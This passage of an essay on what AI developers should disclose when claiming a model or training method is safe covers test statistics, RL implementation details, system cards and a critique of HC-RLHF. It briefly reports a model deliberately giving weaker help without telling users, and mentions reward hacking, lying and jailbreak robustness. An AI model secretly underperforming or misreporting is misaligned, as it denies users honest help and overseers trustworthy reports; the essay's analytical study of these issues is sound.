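The proof behind this test assumes that the answers are independent and that their average is roughly normally distributed. It assumes nothing about how the developer trained the model, so the test would work equally well after PPO, GRPO or a method nobody has described. A reader needs to know which prompts the developer used, how the scorer works and how large the margin of error is.

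The reader also needs to know how many models the developer tested. When $\delta$ is 0.1, a model barely over the limit has almost a 10% chance of passing. If ten such models each take a fresh test, the chance that at least one passes is about 65%. If the developer then reports only a model that passed, the result doesn't give readers the 90% confidence that the test is meant to provide.

It can take care to identify which model was tested. Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 have identical weights but different safeguards, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the two models, which specifies the one used in each evaluation. The card also reports that safety instructions in the system prompt improved Mythos 5.1's handling of harmful requests. *Behold Mythos!* describes how the earlier Claude Fable 5 at first gave deliberately weaker help with some requests about building advanced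 AI, without telling users. Until Anthropic changed this, a test through the public service could have measured the restriction instead of the underlying model.

Knowing the algorithm can still help testers decide what to look for. Accuracy tests missed the overconfidence that GRPO caused in forecasting, so a tester who knows that a developer trained a forecasting model with GRPO has a reason to measure calibration. But the tester would not need to know the algorithm to interpret the result.

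### Why a claim about a method needs settings and code

Reinforcement learning researchers have found that an algorithm's name is not enough information to repeat an experiment. *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* compared three public implementations of TRPO, using the same settings and five seeds for each. On HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, their average rewards were 1,939, 834 and 205. On the one-legged Hopper they were 2,674, 1,303 and 2,828, so the implementation that did worst on the first robot did best on the second. One difference between the implementations was the rule used to update the critic's weights. The paper recommended reporting every setting and implementation detail and publishing the code.

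Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients*, then looked for the details responsible. They listed nine features of OpenAI's standard PPO code that the original PPO paper barely described or left out, such as scaling rewards, clipping large ones and lowering the learning rate over time. They ran PPO and TRPO with and without such features and trained at least 80 agents for each average:

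| Robot | PPO, without | PPO, with | TRPO, without | TRPO, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker2d | 2,735 | 3,292 | 2,791 | 3,050 |
| Hopper | 2,142 | 2,513 | 2,043 | 2,466 |
| Humanoid | 674 | 806 | 586 | 1,030 |

On Humanoid, ordinary PPO code outscores ordinary TRPO code by 220 points, but TRPO leads by 224 when both algorithms have the extra features. Part of that lead may come from tuning, because Engstrom and colleagues searched for the best combination of features for TRPO but used the standard combination for PPO. Even so, the features changed the reward more than the choice of algorithm did on all three robots.

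Some of these features also change the objective. The standard PPO code clips each reward to a fixed range, such as −10 to 10. Suppose a developer subtracts 10 points from the reward for a minor violation and 100 for a severe one. After clipping, training treats the two violations as equally bad. A paper could correctly report the penalties and the use of PPO and still mislead readers about what the model learned to avoid.

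Both studies measured reward, not safety, but the amount of unsafe behavior recorded for CPO in Safety-Gymnasium also varied widely between three codebases. A claim that a method enforces a safety limit should therefore include the settings and code used.

### The evidence that algorithms matter little

The best argument against requiring safety claims to name the algorithm is that other choices may matter much more. *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (Li, 2026) reports about 240 training runs on Qwen models of four sizes, all with the same code and mostly the same settings. Li estimates that changing the loss function moved scores by about 1 percentage point, the general type of training by about 10, and the model's size by about 50. If safety followed the same pattern, a reader would learn far more about a model's safety from its size than from the name of its algorithm.

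The main test was GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. SimPO in the table is a variant of DPO that uses no reference model and adjusts for response length.

| Training | 1.5 billion parameters | 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the starting model | 31.2% | 75.8% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 54.4% | 76.4% |
| DPO | 49.1% | 83.9% |
| SimPO | 38.7% | 85.8% |
| GRPO | 58.0% | Not tested |

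Most of the effect of size predates this training, since the two starting models already differed by 45 points. Someone who has already chosen a starting model can't gain those points by changing anything else, so the figure of 50 is a poor measure of how much the remaining choices matter.

The figure of 1 point comes from 20 variants of DPO, which Li trained five times each at 1.5 billion parameters. After correction for multiple tests, none was significantly better than DPO and only SimPO was significantly worse. But average scores ranged from 38.2% to 53.9%, and DPO's own scores had a standard deviation of 2.3 points. By Colas and colleagues' figures, five runs each are too few to detect a 2.3-point difference reliably, so the experiment could easily have missed differences of several points.

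The repeated runs were also less independent than they appeared. Li found that the training code had not passed the random seed to the part that ordered the data. For 12 of the 20 variants, all five runs ended with exactly the same loss. Li fixed the error and repeated the main comparison at 1.5 billion parameters, and the ranking held. A reader who saw only "five seeds" in a paper could not have found this problem, which is another reason to publish code.

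This debate is also not mainly about variants of DPO. Li tried three forms of GRPO at 1.5 billion parameters, and they scored 58.0%, 39.6% and 5.2%. The two lower scores come from checkpoints after the first of three passes through the data, and the worst run was clearly malfunctioning, so the gaps don't reflect the algorithms alone. Still, two runs described as "GRPO" can score very differently.

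The rankings also changed with scale. SimPO was the worst trained method at 1.5 billion parameters and the best at 7 billion, while supervised fine-tuning went from the best offline method to the worst. Much of the reversal seems to depend on how Li scored the answers. The main score required a particular answer format, and under more lenient scoring SimPO's lead over supervised fine-tuning at 7 billion parameters shrinks from 9.4 points to about 0.6. SimPO still closed a gap of almost 16 points, so a developer can't assume that a comparison on a small model will hold on a large one, and naming the algorithm would not have warned them of this.

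Li measured mathematics and general ability, not safety. On harder mathematics problems and general benchmarks, the trained 1.5-billion-parameter models differed by only about half a point. The choice of algorithm may therefore rarely affect behavior outside the training task, although models with equal ability scores can differ in safety, as the robots in HumanoidVel did. The study is good evidence against expecting every new loss function to produce large differences in ability, but weak evidence about harm.

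### Secrecy and false reassurance

Disclosure can also help a company's competitors. The company may have spent a lot of money finding a training recipe that works, and publishing it would let others use it without paying for the search. The details that help competitors most are also the ones that make a claim about a method checkable, since the full code reveals much more than the name "PPO". A rule that required companies to disclose everything might lead them to publish fewer safety results.

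A company that wants to keep its algorithm secret could show its code to an outside auditor under a confidentiality agreement. It could also repeat its safety training with a second algorithm and publish how much the rate of harm changed, without naming either one. That number would be more useful than a name to readers who want to know whether the result depends on the algorithm.

An algorithm's name can also reassure people without good reason. PPO's clip limit, which sounds like a safety feature, does not strictly bound how far the policy changes. It does not restrain the first step after sampling, and Engstrom and colleagues found that probability ratios regularly exceeded it in their Humanoid runs. The average KL divergence between successive policies stayed small in well-tuned runs, but it followed different patterns with and without the extra code features. A developer whose safety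 claim relies on small updates should report their measured size.

The same applies to algorithms whose descriptions suggest safety. "Constrained" training only means that the developer tried to enforce a limit, and several of the constrained methods covered earlier exceeded their limits. If regulators or customers treated certain names as a mark of quality, developers would have an incentive to use those names without checking the results.

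### What developers disclose

The two leading American developers, OpenAI and Anthropic, do not name their reinforcement learning algorithms in the training sections of their system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) says that OpenAI's reasoning models learn to reason "through reinforcement learning". Anthropic's card refers to "rigorous post-training and fine-tuning" aimed at the values in the company's published constitution for Claude. It also reviews reward hacking and lying in Anthropic's reinforcement learning environments, which tells readers more about the risks of that training than the name of an algorithm would.

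The omission does no harm to most of what these cards report, because they mainly describe tests of finished models. For example, OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra withstood 99.79% of indirect prompt injection attempts, up from 96.23%. Readers can judge that result by the quality of the attacks.

OpenAI attributes Astra's high refusal rates on jailbreak prompts to the model's robustness training. Half of those prompts came from an attacker model that had not produced any training data. This is good evidence that the robustness extends beyond familiar attacks, but it doesn't show which part of training produced the robustness. Astra also differs from its predecessor in its pretraining data and in how OpenAI graded its reinforcement learning, among other things. To support its explanation, OpenAI would need to compare models that differ only in the robustness training. The attribution may well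 be correct, but another developer could not rely on it to choose a training method.

Papers on openly available models can be much more specific. The papers that introduced GRPO and DAPO, for example, give the formulas and the main settings. Researchers could examine the biases in GRPO's normalization only because DeepSeek had described that normalization. But these papers are about mathematical ability, so they don't disclose how models are trained for safety.

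Legal disclosure can serve other purposes. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), produced under the EU's AI Act, covers the types and quantities of training data. Anthropic's separate compliance framework for California's frontier AI law and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI sets out how the company assesses and reduces systemic risks. A summary of training data can help explain what a model knows, but another developer can't use it to determine whether a safety method will work with a different algorithm.

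### A short disclosure list

A claim that a particular model is safe should state:

1. **The system:** the exact version of the model and any safeguards or instructions that ran with it.
2. **The test:** the prompts, the scorer and the margin of error.
3. **The selection:** how many models or checkpoints the developer tested and how it chose the one it reports.

A claim that a method makes models safe should also state:

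4. **The objective in the code:** rewards, costs, limits and KL penalty, including any clipping or rescaling of scores.
5. **The optimizer:** the advantage estimate, normalization, clipping and weight-update rule, with their settings and the code.
6. **The comparison:** everything that differed from the baseline, and how much tuning each side received.
7. **The range:** the numbers of seeds, model sizes and algorithms for which the result held.

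A developer that can't publish items 4 and 5 could let an auditor check them, and could report the results of a test with a second algorithm under item 7. If it does neither, it should limit its claim to the model it tested.

HC-RLHF is a useful case because Chittepu and colleagues make both kinds of claim. They argue that the final test keeps unsafe models from being released, and that the method gives better results than Safe RLHF, an earlier method that maximizes learned helpfulness under a limit on learned harm. Their paper does well on most of the list:

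| Item | What the paper reports |
|---|---|
| System | Three named starting models with 1.5 to 3 billion parameters |
| Test | A learned cost model, 4,000 held-out prompts and a 90% upper bound |
| Selection | 30 trials for the guarantee, in which every model passed |
| Objective | Learned reward and cost, a KL coefficient of 0.1 and the formula for a safety margin |
| Optimizer | RLOO with two responses per prompt; code is public |
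| Comparison | Same reward and cost models; the baseline's advantage estimate is missing |
| Range | One algorithm for HC-RLHF; one run per method at each of five cost limits |

The claim about finished models is the better supported of the two, mainly because of the proof. In the 30 trials, no released model exceeded the limit on a larger set of prompts. With 95% confidence, this rules out a failure rate above about 10%, which matches the chosen $\delta$. But every model passed the test, so the trials provide little evidence of how well it would catch an unsafe one. The guarantee also covers only the average score from the learned cost model, on prompts like those in the test.

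The comparison with Safe RLHF is less conclusive. Chittepu and colleagues describe the safety constraint as the key difference between the methods. They used RLOO for their own method but don't state how the Safe RLHF runs computed the advantage. If those runs used a critic, the algorithm changed along with the constraint, and either change could explain the results.

The new constraint is also much stricter during training. HC-RLHF adds a margin to the estimated cost before comparing it with the limit. If each estimate uses 128 responses, as the reported batch size on four processors suggests, the published formula gives a margin of about half a standard deviation. The margin in the final test is only about 0.02 standard deviations. HC-RLHF's models met limits of −9 and −12 that the Safe RLHF models missed. One would expect this from a method that targets a cost well below the limit, but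 with only one run each, chance could also have contributed.

On 100 new prompts, an AI judge rated the answer from HC-RLHF's 3-billion-parameter Llama model less harmful 46 times and the answer from Safe RLHF's 29 times, with 25 ties. If the models were equally harmless, a gap at least this large would occur about 6% of the time. Training Safe RLHF with RLOO and a limit lowered by the same margin, over several seeds, would show whether HC-RLHF's training adds anything beyond a stricter target.
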